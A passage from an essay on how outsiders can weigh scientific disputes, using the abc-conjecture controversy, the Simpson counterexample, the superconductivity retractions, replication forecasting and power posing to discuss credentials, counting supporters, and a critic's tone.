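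Mochizuki and his opponents give very different accounts of how many people understand the theory. According to the 2025 report, IUT now consists of five papers in two journals, with five surveys, and mathematicians have verified it "countless times". In *ABC is Still a Conjecture*, a post from around the time of publication, Woit wrote that belief in the proof seemed limited to a small circle in Kyoto and Nottingham, and that the organizers of a conference on the theory did not seem to have found a participant from anywhere else. Woit had taken a side, so an onlooker shouldn't rely on his description alone, but could ask for the name of one mathematician outside that circle who can explain the disputed step to a sceptical specialist. Perelman's proof had several such people within four years.

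It matters which part of the work other people use. IUT draws on anabelian geometry, a field that studies how much of a geometric object one can reconstruct from a group of symmetries. Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* describes mathematicians who are trying to stop the dispute from overshadowing that field. Boyd had also mentioned that Stix works with people close to RIMS. The commenter who quoted Scholze replied, correctly, that this is no argument for IUT. People can use the surrounding mathematics without relying on Corollary 3.12, just as psychologists could go on studying positive emotions without the figure 2.9013.

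Kirti Joshi, a mathematician at the University of Arizona who has studied the theory, faults both sides. Mochizuki's argument compares quantities across many "arithmetic holomorphic structures", which are, roughly, different versions of the same arithmetic. Joshi (2025), in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, says that Mochizuki never clearly proved that many such structures exist, and that without this even Theorem 3.11 cannot be completely proved. According to Joshi, Scholze and Stix noticed the problem in 2018 but wrongly argued that many such structures cannot exist. Joshi says that his own work defines the structures precisely and gives many examples.

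Joshi therefore accepts a version of the weaker claim and rejects the stronger one. His criticism of Mochizuki is more informative, since he is trying to make the general strategy work and would have had an easier time if the original proof were complete. His criticism of Scholze and Stix supports his own programme, so an onlooker should give it less weight until other specialists have confirmed his constructions. Mochizuki has not welcomed Joshi's efforts, and the 2025 report compares a series of preprints that use the term "arithmetic holomorphic structure" to a chatbot's hallucinations.

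Joshi also puts the difficulty earlier than Scholze and Stix did, in Theorem 3.11. Mochizuki, from the opposite side, similarly writes in the 2026 report that the step to Corollary 3.12 is not so difficult, and that understanding it properly shows that the real interest lies in how one proves the theorem. If they are right, even a complete explanation of that step might only move the dispute back to Theorem 3.11.

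### The attempts to formalize the theory

Mochizuki's current hope is Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step of a proof. He values it mainly as a way to communicate. He says mathematicians won't study his papers without a clear summary of the argument, but can't properly understand a summary without studying the papers. He argues that a machine-checked record could give them confidence without requiring them to trust anybody.

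The April 2026 report divides the work into five stages and places the project early in the first, the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12. Mochizuki says that his group has written "skeletal" code for the last part of that step, and that this code conveyed the logic to arithmetic geometers who knew Lean well but IUT only superficially. The code was not yet detailed enough to release.

The existing code covers only part of the step. Mochizuki has split the derivation by inserting an intermediate statement, "Theorem 3.11.5", which does not appear in the original papers. The code covers the derivation from that statement to the corollary, and his group is still writing code for the earlier part. A computer can confirm that the corollary follows from the intermediate statement, but if the disputed comparison is already built into that statement, the check doesn't test it. Outsiders can't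 find out whether the comparison is built in until the code is public.

A second group has tried to prepare the theory for Lean. ZEN University in Japan announced Project LANA in March 2026, after preparatory work that began in autumn 2023. *ZEN Mathematics Center Announces New Project LANA for Computer-Assisted Verification of IUT* (2026) names partners at Utrecht University and the University of Alberta. In July 2026 the project published an interim report, which ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) summarizes. The derivation of Corollary 3.12 from Theorem 3.11 remained unclear, at least to many of the project's members.

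Project LANA named two places where it got stuck. First, Mochizuki calculates the size of one object, the "q-pilot", in two ways and treats the results as "tautologically equivalent", but the papers do not clearly explain why they are equivalent. Second, the algorithm has several possible outputs, and the papers do not clearly explain how Mochizuki identifies one of them with the data that the input determines. Mochizuki accused Scholze and Stix in 2018 of treating different things as the same, and the project is now asking him why two things in his own argument are the same.

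Woit concluded in *Various and Sundry* that the project had found a precise gap exactly where Scholze and Stix had said there was one. But the project's members suspend judgment on whether there is a gap or they don't yet understand the theory deeply enough. Citing the July report as a refutation therefore overstates its conclusion.

The report is still fairly strong evidence for the weaker claim. The project's members chose to spend years on the theory, are in contact with its author and want to write it in Lean. If the logic of the step were as simple as Mochizuki says, most of them would probably have understood it by now. The report also makes the dispute much easier to follow, because onlookers can now watch for direct answers to two short questions. An answer that the members accepted would be worth far more than another general account of how people have misunderstood the theory.

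In 2018, an onlooker already had enough reason to treat the abc conjecture as unproved. Specialists had made a specific objection to a step that the whole proof needed, and nobody had answered it to their satisfaction. The onlooker didn't need to judge whether the theory could ever work. By July 2026, the case that the published argument was incomplete was considerably stronger, but Scholze's claim that nothing like it can work remained open.

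### The proof announced in December 2026

On 7 December 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and a colleague had proved the abc conjecture while working "heavily heavily" with the company's AI model Claude. Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026) reports that his list also included Vojta's conjecture, a more general statement that implies abc. He said the key had been finding the right definition. As Raw Story and 鹭羽 describe it, the announcement does not draw on Mochizuki's theory.

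As of 8 December, the proofs were not public. According to Haberler's *Anthropic matematikçisi Levent Alpöge, Claude'la abc sanısını çözdüklerini iddia etti* (2026), Alpöge had shared 41 Lean files. They state the results precisely, but in place of each proof they have "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The number theorist Daniel Litt pointed out that the files contained only statements and said he expected the proofs shortly. Alpöge said they would be out soon.

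There is good reason to expect the abc statements to hold up. Less than three weeks earlier, Alpöge had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis built with Claude, and the teams behind Lean certified it the next day. The abc statements are also unusually definite. By 鹭羽's account, they give an explicit formula for the constant in the inequality, whereas the usual conjecture is only that some constant exists. But onlookers can't yet apply any of this section's signs to the new proof, because there is no argument to object to. The rule about providing full details promptly applies here too, but a wait of a few days hardly breaches it.

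A Lean-checked proof of the abc conjecture that doesn't use Corollary 3.12 would settle the conjecture but not the dispute over the corollary, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. For example, crossing out the sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. Mochizuki's corollary is supposed to imply the abc conjecture, but proving the conjecture another way would not prove the corollary, let alone show that it follows from Theorem 3.11.

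A new proof of the conjecture should barely change anyone's estimate of whether Mochizuki's argument is valid. Suppose an onlooker thought the conjecture 95% likely to be true and gave his argument a 5% chance of being valid. The argument can be valid only if the conjecture is true, so a proof raises the 5% to 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%. Alpöge also said he was certain that Scholze and collaborators had reached some of the results on his list first. That reflects well on Scholze as a mathematician, but it isn't evidence for or against what he and Stix wrote about Corollary 3.12.

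The announcement may make the old dispute harder to settle, since fewer people will want to spend years on a doubtful proof of a known theorem. Project LANA also aims to build a Lean library for anabelian geometry, which gives it another reason to continue.

The hiring committee could face the same problem. If another mathematician proved the candidate's theorem by a different method, the committee would know that the theorem is true but not whether the candidate had proved it.

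## Weighing credentials, track records and numbers of supporters

Suppose the notes and replies leave the committee member undecided. Eight of ten specialists say the theorem is fine, and two say it isn't. The candidate holds a famous fellowship, but the critic was right about somebody else's proof three years ago. An onlooker who relies on these facts, none of which is about the lemma itself, is *deferring*, which means believing something because a person or group judged more competent believes it.

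Hardwig argues for deferring to specialists because people who insisted on checking everything would end up with worse beliefs. His argument doesn't settle which specialists to defer to when they disagree, or how much the number on each side should count.

### Anderson's criteria

In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson set out criteria that anyone with a high-school education and web access could use to judge scientific testimony. She asks whether the people making a scientific claim are in a position to know, are honest, and answer objections.

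She ranks people's expertise on a ladder with eight rungs. Laypeople are at the bottom, followed by people with a science degree, scientists from other fields, scientists trained in the field, and those who publish in it regularly. The field's leaders are at the top. The weight of a person's opinion rises with each rung, most steeply from regular publication upwards.

Signs of dishonesty include faked data, quotations out of context and persistent misrepresentation of opponents. People evade accountability if they refuse without good reason to share data, take their ideas to the press before making their case to experts, or repeat a claim after a public refutation without responding to it. In Anderson's example, someone says that there are no transitional fossils, a palaeontologist describes a line of them leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the first person repeats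 the claim. Even a listener who knows nothing about whales can see that this doesn't answer the palaeontologist. A false objection, such as that two of the animals were reptiles, would at least have addressed the evidence.

Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until the vast majority of a varied group of researchers agree, and then to accept the consensus even if a few scientists dissent. She tests this advice on climate change, using evidence she found through a simple web search. In one survey of the climate literature, 75% of papers accepted or took for granted that people are warming the climate, 25% took no position, and none rejected it.

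This is good advice about climate change, which thousands of people study in many different ways. It is less helpful with a single theorem or experiment, because usually nobody has surveyed the specialists, and those who seem to agree may have said nothing because they never checked the result.

### Choosing the right field

A person's place on Anderson's ladder also depends on which field the question belongs to. In the dispute over positivity ratios, Fredrickson was near the top of a ladder for psychology, and Brown, a part-time master's student, was near the bottom. But the disputed step was about differential equations, on which Sokal, a mathematical physicist, was better qualified than either. Anderson gives extra credit to outsiders with relevant skills, such as a statistician who judges a field's use of statistics, but still places them below every scientist trained in the field. That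 seems wrong when the whole dispute is about statistics.

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne warns against the opposite mistake in *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the source of the term Levy borrowed. His trespassers judge questions in another field but lack its evidence, its skills or both. One example is Linus Pauling, a chemist with two Nobel Prizes who promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. Ballantyne adds that many questions belong to several fields, so almost anyone who answers them alone is trespassing to some extent.

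The hockey-stick dispute was partly of this kind. McIntyre's career in mineral exploration was no great handicap on the statistical question of whether the centring was wrong. But a botanist's opinion should count for more than his on whether bristlecone pines record temperature. An onlooker should therefore identify the disputed step before looking up anyone's credentials. In the hiring case, a little-known specialist who works with such lemmas every week is a better guide than a famous mathematician from another area.

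Credentials also go out of date. Grundmann points out that degrees, awards and citations mostly reflect past achievements, and gives the example of Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later denied that a virus causes AIDS. Citation counts can also mislead in a dispute, because controversial papers tend to be cited often.

Thomas and Buckmaster's *Expertise and public policy* (2013), a guide for Australian policy makers, recommends five questions much like Goldman's five sources of evidence. It acknowledges that each question has weaknesses but argues that they are more reliable in combination. That is true only if the answers come from different evidence. A candidate's fellowship, invited lectures and prestigious job may all result from the same theorem. If so, each adds little to the others, and none of them supports the lemma.

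### What a majority of eight to two is worth

The same problem arises when onlookers count supporters. Suppose each of ten specialists has an 80% chance of judging the theorem correctly, whether it is sound or not. Eight call it sound and two call it unsound. If it is sound, eight specialists were right and two were wrong, and if it is unsound, the reverse happened. The likelihood ratio in favour of the majority is

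$$\frac{0.8^8 \times 0.2^2}{0.2^8 \times 0.8^2} = \left(\frac{0.8}{0.2}\right)^{8-2} = 4^6 = 4{,}096$$

An onlooker who started at 50% should now be 99.98% sure that the theorem is sound. This formula uses only the difference in size between the two camps, so a vote of 106 to 100 would be just as convincing. Most people would be less sure after such a vote, and they would be right to suspect that the specialists had not judged independently.

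The calculation is valid only if all ten people read the proof and made up their own minds. If some are repeating a colleague's opinion, the onlooker should count separate readings instead of people.

| How the ten specialists reached their opinions | Readings for and against | Likelihood ratio for the majority | Chance that the majority is right, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten read the proof | 8 and 2 | 4,096 | 99.98% |
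| The majority relies on three readers, and both dissenters read it | 3 and 2 | 4 | 80% |
| Each camp repeats one reader's opinion | 1 and 1 | 1 | 50% |
| The majority repeats one reader's opinion, and both dissenters read it | 1 and 2 | 1/4 | 20% |

In the last row, the same eight-to-two vote favours the minority. The committee member could find out which row applies by emailing the specialists to ask whether each has read the proof of the lemma. Asking this requires no knowledge of the subject.

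Some philosophers think this gives too little credit to people who rely on others. In *When experts disagree*, David Coady replies to Goldman that a follower's agreement can still be evidence if the follower is good at choosing whom to follow. Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that people who depend on a colleague may still watch for signs that the colleague is mistaken, so their continued agreement can also be evidence.

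The same arithmetic shows how much Coady's point could matter. Suppose only two of the ten specialists have read the proof, and they disagree. Each of the other eight follows one of them, and picks the correct reader 60% of the time. If the eight choose independently and split seven to one, the likelihood ratio is (0.6/0.4)⁶, or about 11. This is far below 4,096 but still enough to raise 50% to 92%, so the followers' views should not be ignored altogether. If they all follow whichever reader is more famous, they have in effect made a single choice, and the likelihood ratio is at most 1.5.

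### Simpson's counterexample

In 1991, Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky published a theorem in topology, the study of the features of shapes that survive stretching and bending. It concerned Alexander Grothendieck's idea of describing a space algebraically by recording its points, the paths between points, the deformations of one path into another, the deformations of those deformations, and so on. Kapranov and Voevodsky claimed that a simple "strict" version of this structure, called an ∞-groupoid, could describe every space up to stretching and bending. In the strict version, the rules for combining paths and deformations hold exactly.

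In *Homotopy types of strict 3-groupoids*, posted in October 1998, the mathematician Carlos Simpson argued that the strict version fails for the surface of an ordinary sphere. The main idea takes only a few lines. Let a and b be two deformations of a path that stays at one point, and let e be the deformation that does nothing. One can combine deformations one after the other, written a · b, or side by side, written a ∘ b. In the strict version, the two operations obey an exact rule:

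$$(a \circ b)\cdot(c \circ d) = (a \cdot c)\circ(b \cdot d)$$

Inserting e in two different ways gives

$$a \cdot b = (a \circ e)\cdot(e \circ b) = (a \cdot e)\circ(e \cdot b) = a \circ b$$

$$a \cdot b = (e \circ a)\cdot(b \circ e) = (e \cdot b)\circ(a \cdot e) = b \circ a$$

So the two ways of combining are identical, and the order makes no difference. In a real space, swapping the order requires a further deformation. On a sphere, these deformations contain information about the shape, which the strict version loses.

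Simpson wrote that specialists had in principle known about this problem for some time. Earlier negative results, by Ronald Brown and Philip Higgins among others, used a stricter definition or one particular way of converting the algebra back into a space, so they did not directly contradict the theorem. Simpson's argument covered any reasonable way of making that conversion, including Kapranov and Voevodsky's. He concluded that if two of their preliminary results were true, their main result was false.

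Simpson could not say where their proof went wrong. He suspected that the problem came from "do nothing" operations like e, and proposed that a theory might work if those operations alone were less strict. *Non-unital polygraphs form a presheaf category* (2017) calls this idea Simpson's conjecture. The two papers still contradicted each other, and *Weak identity arrows in higher categories* describes Simpson as concluding that one of them must contain an error.

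### Why nobody settled the matter for fifteen years

Voevodsky won a Fields Medal in 2002 for other work. In a lecture, *Univalent Foundations* (2014), and in the newsletter of the Institute for Advanced Study (2014), where he worked, he said that he had remained sure of the theorem until the autumn of 2013. He and Kapranov had considered a similar criticism and "convinced each other that it did not apply". Both were excellent mathematicians, but they shared a proof and an answer to the objection, so they count as close to a single reading in the table above.

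Voevodsky gives two reasons why the conflict went unresolved. First, Simpson had not found the mistake in the proof, so it was unclear whether the error was in the theorem or in his counterexample. Second, mathematicians rely on "a complex system of mutual trust based on reputations", and both Voevodsky and Kapranov had strong reputations by 1998. Other researchers doubted the theorem and stopped using it, but nobody challenged the two men about it.

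The doubters' behaviour was better evidence than their silence. In 2005, an onlooker who asked whether anyone had refuted Simpson or publicly challenged Voevodsky would have heard "no" to both questions. The onlooker would have learned much more by asking topologists whether they would build on the theorem. By 2012, a year before Voevodsky accepted Simpson's result, the specialist paper *On homotopy types modelized by strict ∞-groupoids* treated it as proved.

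Finding the mistake took until 2020. Hadzihasanovic (2020), in *Diagrammatic sets and rewriting in weak higher categories*, traced it to one sentence in the proof of Lemma 3.4. Others had already suspected that sentence, and he gave a counterexample to it. He also proved a version of the first half of Kapranov and Voevodsky's argument, so part of their approach had been sound. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Publications*, a list of Voevodsky's papers, now carries a warning that Simpson showed the main theorem to be false.

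Reputation still has some value as evidence. Simpson was himself an established researcher at France's national research agency, and onlookers had good reason to think that both he and the authors were competent. Simpson stood out because he had a specific counterexample that agreed with several earlier results, and the authors' greater fame did little to help onlookers judge whether it was correct.

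Voevodsky had a second such experience with a paper he wrote in 1992–93. Several groups of mathematicians studied it in seminars and used it in their own work, but none noticed that a key lemma was false. He discovered the error only in 1999–2000, while giving lectures at which Pierre Deligne, another Fields medallist, took notes and checked every step. A weaker lemma turned out to be enough for all the applications. Voevodsky said that when a trusted author gives a difficult technical argument that resembles correct ones, people hardly ever check it in detail.

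Even separate readings may be worth little if the readers all tend to miss the same thing. Suppose a lemma is false, and each person who reads it for a seminar has a 10% chance of noticing. The probability that ten readers all miss the error is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If nobody would object to a true lemma, the silence of ten such readers has a likelihood ratio of only about 2.9 in the lemma's favour. The silence of a single reader who checks every step and would catch the error 90% of the time has a ratio of 10. In the hiring case, it would be worth asking the eight supporters whether they read the lemma and how closely.

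### Hirsch, Dias and the standard theory of superconductivity

A critic's record can mislead too. Jorge Hirsch, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, is best known outside his field for the h-index, a measure of how often other researchers cite someone's papers. He has argued for decades that the standard theory of superconductivity is wrong. According to that theory, published in 1957, vibrations in the crystal cause electrons in many materials to form pairs that can carry current without resistance. Most physicists accept it for those materials.

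In October 2020, Ranga Dias of the University of Rochester and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that a compound of carbon, sulfur and hydrogen was superconducting at about 15 °C, under enormous pressure. If correct, this was the first superconductor to work at room temperature. Hirsch asked for the raw data behind the magnetic measurements, which the team released about a year later. He and Dirk van der Marel, a physicist in Geneva, then argued that the published values did not look like the result of subtracting a background signal from measurements in the usual way. *Nature* retracted the paper in September 2022, citing the way the team had processed those data. The authors maintained that the raw data still supported their main claims. In March 2023, *Nature* published a second paper by Dias and colleagues, about a compound of lutetium, hydrogen and nitrogen, and retracted it that November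 at the request of most of its authors.

Before the first retraction, onlookers could have made the mistake of dismissing Hirsch's objection because he held an unpopular view of superconductivity. His objection was about how the team had turned one set of numbers into another, which other physicists could examine without adopting his theory. Anderson does count "crackpot theories" in other areas against a person, but only if the general public knows them to be baseless, and Hirsch's theory doesn't fit that description.

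The retractions are a good reason to take Hirsch seriously the next time he questions a data set, but they are almost no evidence that he is right about the standard theory of why electrons pair up. They would support his view only if his success were more likely when the theory is wrong than when it is right. A careful reader could find a problem in the processing of one data set in either case, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

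Hirsch has also disputed superconductivity in other hydrogen-rich compounds, including a form of hydrogen sulfide that most specialists accept as a superconductor. These disputes are closer to the ones he got right, so his record should count for something here. But his theory leads him to doubt all such reports. Someone who rejects ten claims, two of which are false, will be right about both false ones even if they can't tell them from the other eight. An onlooker who wants to use a critic's record should therefore ask what the critic accepted as well as rejected, and give most credit for specific errors the critic found that other people later confirmed.

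### How well groups predict replication

People rarely measure how good a community's judgement was. Researchers have done so in the social sciences by repeating hundreds of published studies and asking others to predict the results beforehand. Many of these forecasts come from *prediction markets*, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if a replication succeeds. The final price serves as an estimate of the probability of success.

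In 2015, Anna Dreber and colleagues reported on markets in which researchers bet on whether psychology studies would replicate. If a price above 50% counts as a prediction of success, the markets correctly predicted 71% of the 41 completed replications. In 2018, Colin Camerer and colleagues published replications of 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. Thirteen (62%) succeeded, and the average market price had been 63%. Across four such projects covering 103 findings, the markets were right 73% of the time, according to *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025).

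Laypeople do somewhat worse, but better than one might expect. *What Does It Mean if the Public Is Decent at Predicting Replication* (2020), a Social Science Space interview with the Amsterdam psychologists Suzanne Hoogeveen and Alexandra Sarafoglou, describes a study they ran with Eric-Jan Wagenmakers. In it, 233 people without professional training predicted whether 27 findings would replicate. Those who read only a short description were right 59% of the time, compared with 67% for those who were also told, with an explanation in words, how strong the original statistical evidence was.

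The newest large study comes from SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts for 3,000 papers, collected by two teams. One team used surveys and prediction markets. The other had small groups discuss each claim, then combined their members' private estimates. Both teams tested their forecasts against 37 replications.

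| Forecasters | Findings tested | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in four earlier market projects | 103 | 73% |
| Laypeople with a description only | 27 | 59% |
| Laypeople who also knew the strength of the evidence | 27 | 67% |
| Beginners in group discussions, COVID-19 preprints | 29 | 69% |
| Experienced participants in group discussions, COVID-19 preprints | 29 | 61% |
| SCORE surveys and markets | 37 | 73% (median across methods) |
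| SCORE group discussions | 37 | 68% (median across methods) |

The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports higher figures, 76% and 78%, for the two SCORE teams, but those are the best results from several ways of scoring or combining the forecasts. With only 37 replications, chance could easily move either median by seven percentage points, so the difference between the teams means little.

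An accuracy figure needs a baseline, as the results for COVID-19 preprints show. The beginners knew less about statistics and had published less than the experienced participants, but were at least as accurate at predicting which findings would replicate (the difference was not statistically significant). However, neither group clearly beat the 66% accuracy of answering "yes" every time, since 19 of the 29 findings replicated.

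Distinguished experts can also predict poorly. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* describes a project in which researchers with an average of about 90 publications predicted the outcomes of five replications of mouse experiments in cancer biology. None of the five replications succeeded, and the researchers were right about statistical significance only 30% of the time. Despite their strong credentials, they were too confident in the published literature, though five experiments are too few for a general conclusion.

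Other groups have also been too optimistic. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026), markets predicted that 70% of a set of classic experiments on social psychology and decision making would replicate, but only 57% did. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) also finds that earlier markets were too optimistic, though the statistical evidence for this is weak. It suggests that a simple statistical measure could forecast replication about as well at much lower cost.

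Fully automatic forecasts have a mixed record. None of the three systems built for SCORE was consistently effective. The Center for Open Science then ran a public competition, and its *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* reports that all 15 teams in the second round beat a forecaster who gives every finding a 50% chance, but only 8 of 15 did so in the third. Still, 61% of the findings the programs rated highest in the third round replicated, against 29% of those they rated lowest. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, let programs and people trade in the same market. These mixed markets usually matched or beat programs alone, but each field had only five findings, so one lucky guess changes a field's score by 20 percentage points.

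The replication rate may be more useful than any of the forecasts for judging a critic. In SCORE, 49% of 164 papers from 2009 to 2018 replicated by the most common criterion. So when a critic says that a typical social science finding from those years won't replicate, an onlooker should start by giving the critic about a 50% chance of being right, not the 20% used in the hiring example. The critic's explanation may still be wrong, since a replication can fail by chance or because it studied different people.

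A group forecast can move that estimate, but not very far. If a group is right 73% of the time, whichever way the replication turns out, its forecast has a likelihood ratio of 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7. An onlooker who gave the critic a 20% chance of being right should raise that to about 40% after learning that such a group also expected the replication to fail. Chandrashekar and colleagues, who ran both the markets and the replications, concluded that replicating a study is much more informative than forecasting the result.

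## What a critic's tone does and does not show

In the hiring case, suppose the critic's next note calls the candidate a fraud who can't do basic algebra. Some committee members will stop reading, while others will think that nobody would write such a thing without proof. Both groups are treating the insult as evidence about the lemma, but it is evidence only if harsh critics are right more often, or less often, than polite ones. Psychologists have run many experiments on how tone affects what people believe, but nobody seems to have measured whether tone predicts who is right.

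### How tone changes what people believe

Lars König and Regina Jucks (2019) showed people an online scientific debate and varied one speaker's language. For example, "a series of methodological mistakes" in the neutral version became "a series of really dumb methodological mistakes" in the aggressive version. The accusation was the same, but people who watched the aggressive version trusted the speaker less, found his information less credible and felt they had learned less.

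Rudeness may lower readers' opinion of the speakers more than their opinion of the findings. In *Keep Calm in Heated Debates*, Tkotz, Kienhues and colleagues gave 222 prospective teachers either a neutral or an uncivil version of a newspaper article about two disagreeing experts. Readers of the uncivil version rated the experts lower on expertise, integrity and benevolence, but the two groups did not differ in how useful they thought the findings would be in a classroom.

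Readers also find writers less credible when their language is enthusiastic or positive. In *Influence of Enthusiastic Language on the Credibility of Health Information*, a forum author who wrote enthusiastically got lower ratings for expertise and credibility than one who wrote neutrally, though the researchers had expected the opposite. *Effects of Positive Language and Profession on Trustworthiness and Credibility* reports a similar result for positive language. Describing the author as a scientist or a lobbyist made no significant difference in that experiment, but only one sentence mentioned the author's job, so some readers may have missed it.

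A critic can also persuade people by being consistent, even when wrong. In 1969, Serge Moscovici and colleagues showed groups of six people 36 blue slides and asked them to name the colour aloud. Two of the six worked for the experimenters. The other four said "green" in about 8% of their answers when those two called every slide green, and in about 1% when the two said "green" only two-thirds of the time. In 1994, Wendy Wood and colleagues combined 97 studies of minority influence and also found that consistent minorities had more effect. An onlooker who finds a critic more convincing after a fifth note should check whether that note contained anything new.

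### Whether tone predicts who is right

No published study seems to have compared how often harsh and polite critics turn out to be right. The nearest is probably a 2024 study by Michal Herzenstein and colleagues, who analysed the wording of 299 social science studies that others had tried to replicate. The studies that replicated tended to have detailed, confident write-ups, while the others were vaguer and used more upbeat, persuasive language. But this analysis covered how researchers describe their own results, not how they criticize someone else's.

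To test directly whether tone is related to correctness, one group of raters could score old criticisms for harshness while specialists read versions with the insults removed and determined which were correct. The comment site PubPeer probably has enough material.

Until somebody does this, a harsh tone could plausibly count either for or against a critic. A critic who is right and has been ignored for three years has a reason to be angry, but so does a critic who is wrong and can't see why nobody agrees. Suppose 30% of critics who are right turn harsh, and 40% of critics who are wrong do. If an onlooker starts out thinking a critic has a 20% chance of being right, learning that the critic is harsh would lower that estimate to about 16%. With the two percentages swapped, the estimate would rise to 25%. One checked counterexample could change it much more.

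Tone can become more informative because of how criticism reaches people. Imagine 50 polite and 50 harsh criticisms, with ten correct in each group. People pass on half of the correct polite ones but only a tenth of the mistaken polite ones, which they find dull. They pass on half of the harsh ones, whether correct or mistaken, because fights are entertaining. An outsider then hears five correct and four mistaken polite criticisms, and five correct and 20 mistaken harsh ones. Of the criticisms that reach the outsider, 56% of the polite ones are correct but only 20% of the harsh ones, although both groups were equally accurate to begin with. These figures are invented, but this kind of selection is a reason for extra caution about a criticism that one knows only from an online argument.

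It often helps to rewrite the criticism without the insults. Yarkoni (2016), in *There is no “tone” problem in psychology*, imagines a critic shouting that only a buffoon would fail to model the stimulus as a random factor. Removing the insult leaves a statistical objection that a colleague can check, that the analysis ignores how results might vary with different pictures or words. If the critic had written only that the author was in it for the speaking fees, a colleague would have no claim about the result to check.

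### Power posing

In 2010, the psychologists Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported an experiment in which 42 people held either expansive, dominant postures or closed ones. Afterwards, the expansive group had more testosterone and less of the stress hormone cortisol, took more risks and felt more powerful. Cuddy then gave a TED talk about the experiment and said that such poses could "significantly change the way your life unfolds", as quoted in Fortune (2016). The talk had 43 million views by October 2017, according to *Powerless Posing* (2017).

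Eva Ranehill, Anna Dreber and four colleagues published a larger replication in 2015. They gave instructions by computer so the experimenter did not know who was holding which pose. With 200 people, they had a better than 95% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original.

| Experiment | Participants | Feelings of power | Hormones | Risk-taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2010 | 42 | Higher | More testosterone, less cortisol | More |
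| Replication, 2015 | 200 | Higher | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Smith and Apicella | 247 men, after a contest | No main effect | No main effect | No main effect |

The last row comes from a later study that Pacific Standard's *Power Poses May Not Work After All* describes.

The critics agreed on the main point but expressed it very differently. Ranehill and colleagues politely listed differences between the two experiments that might explain the conflicting results, and called for more research. Joe Simmons and Uri Simonsohn examined the published studies with a *p-curve*, which shows how the statistically significant results are distributed. A real effect produces many results far below the usual 5% threshold, whereas chance alone spreads them evenly below it. They concluded that the evidence seemed "too fragile" to recommend power posing to anyone, in a sentence quoted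 by Clear Admit.

Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, was much blunter and kept returning to the subject. He wrote about the replication in Gelman (2015), *Low-power pose*, and later criticized the research in *Slate* with Kaiser Fung. By September 2016 he was using power posing as an example of what was wrong with a whole style of psychology, which he called a "dead paradigm". Cuddy answered the *Slate* article by saying she respectfully disagreed with Simonsohn and his colleagues. In 2018 she and two co-authors published their own p-curve of a larger set of studies, and they said it clearly supported power-posing effects. An onlooker judging by manners would have sided with Cuddy over Gelman, but could not have chosen between Cuddy and Ranehill.

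On 25 September 2016, Carney announced that she no longer believed the effects were real. Her statement, which Decision Science News' *Power pose co-author* reprints, lists faults that outsiders could not have known about. The team had tested something like 25 people, then 10, 7 and 5, checking the result along the way, and had excluded five, which left the 42 participants. If researchers stop as soon as a result is significant, four such checks roughly double the 5% risk of a false positive. The team had also asked many questions about feeling powerful and kept the ones that "worked". Participants learned immediately whether they had won their gamble. Only those who gambled could win, and winning can itself raise testosterone.

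Carney said that the replication and the p-curve had changed her mind. She had reviewed the replication for the journal and strongly favoured publishing it. The evidence she named came from the more restrained critics, though Gelman's posts may well have helped people notice it. Her concession was more useful to an onlooker than anything either side had said about the other, but it did not settle every claim. In 2022, Robert Körner and colleagues combined 128 experiments on body positions and found effects on what people said they felt, less certain effects on behaviour, and none on hormones.

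Concessions like Carney's may be rare partly because scientists misjudge how conceding would affect their reputations. In 2015, Adam Fetterman and Kai Sassenberg surveyed 281 published scientists and found that they overestimated how much a failed replication would hurt an author's reputation. The respondents also thought better of an author who admitted being wrong than of one who didn't. However, they were judging hypothetical cases, whereas an author who admits a mistake has to face colleagues. Decision Science News welcomed Carney's statement, remarking that good scientists change their views when the evidence changes. An author who expects jeering instead has another reason to keep quiet, so harsh critics may be discouraging admissions that would prove them right.

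### The argument about "methodological terrorism"

Shortly before Carney's announcement, a draft magazine column by Susan Fiske, a past president of the Association for Psychological Science, leaked. Discover reported that in the draft Fiske called online critics "bullies" and "destructo-critics" and accused them of "methodological terrorism". The published version, *A Call to Change Science’s Culture of Shaming*, changed "terrorism" to "intimidation" and called the worst cases rare.

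Fiske described students who were giving up on academic careers, assistant professors afraid to come up for tenure and senior colleagues retiring early. More than one researcher told her that someone had asked for a different data set every week for months. Critics had reportedly written to tenure committees and implicated people's relatives. She named nobody because, she said, the dozens of people who had spoken to her feared retaliation. Cuddy later described her own treatment as bullying, and BusinessWest quotes the psychologist Jay Van Bavel as saying Cuddy had been "the target of mockery and meanness".

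Yarkoni did not doubt that such people existed, but objected that Fiske gave no idea how common they were. He rewrote her paragraph twice, with students fleeing bad statistics in one version and cruel supervisors in the other, and both sounded equally alarming. Gelman's *What has happened down here is the winds have changed* (2016) added that for each career damaged by criticism, there might be three careful young researchers who had lost jobs to people with flashy, unreliable findings. That number is also a guess, because neither side had counted the people affected.

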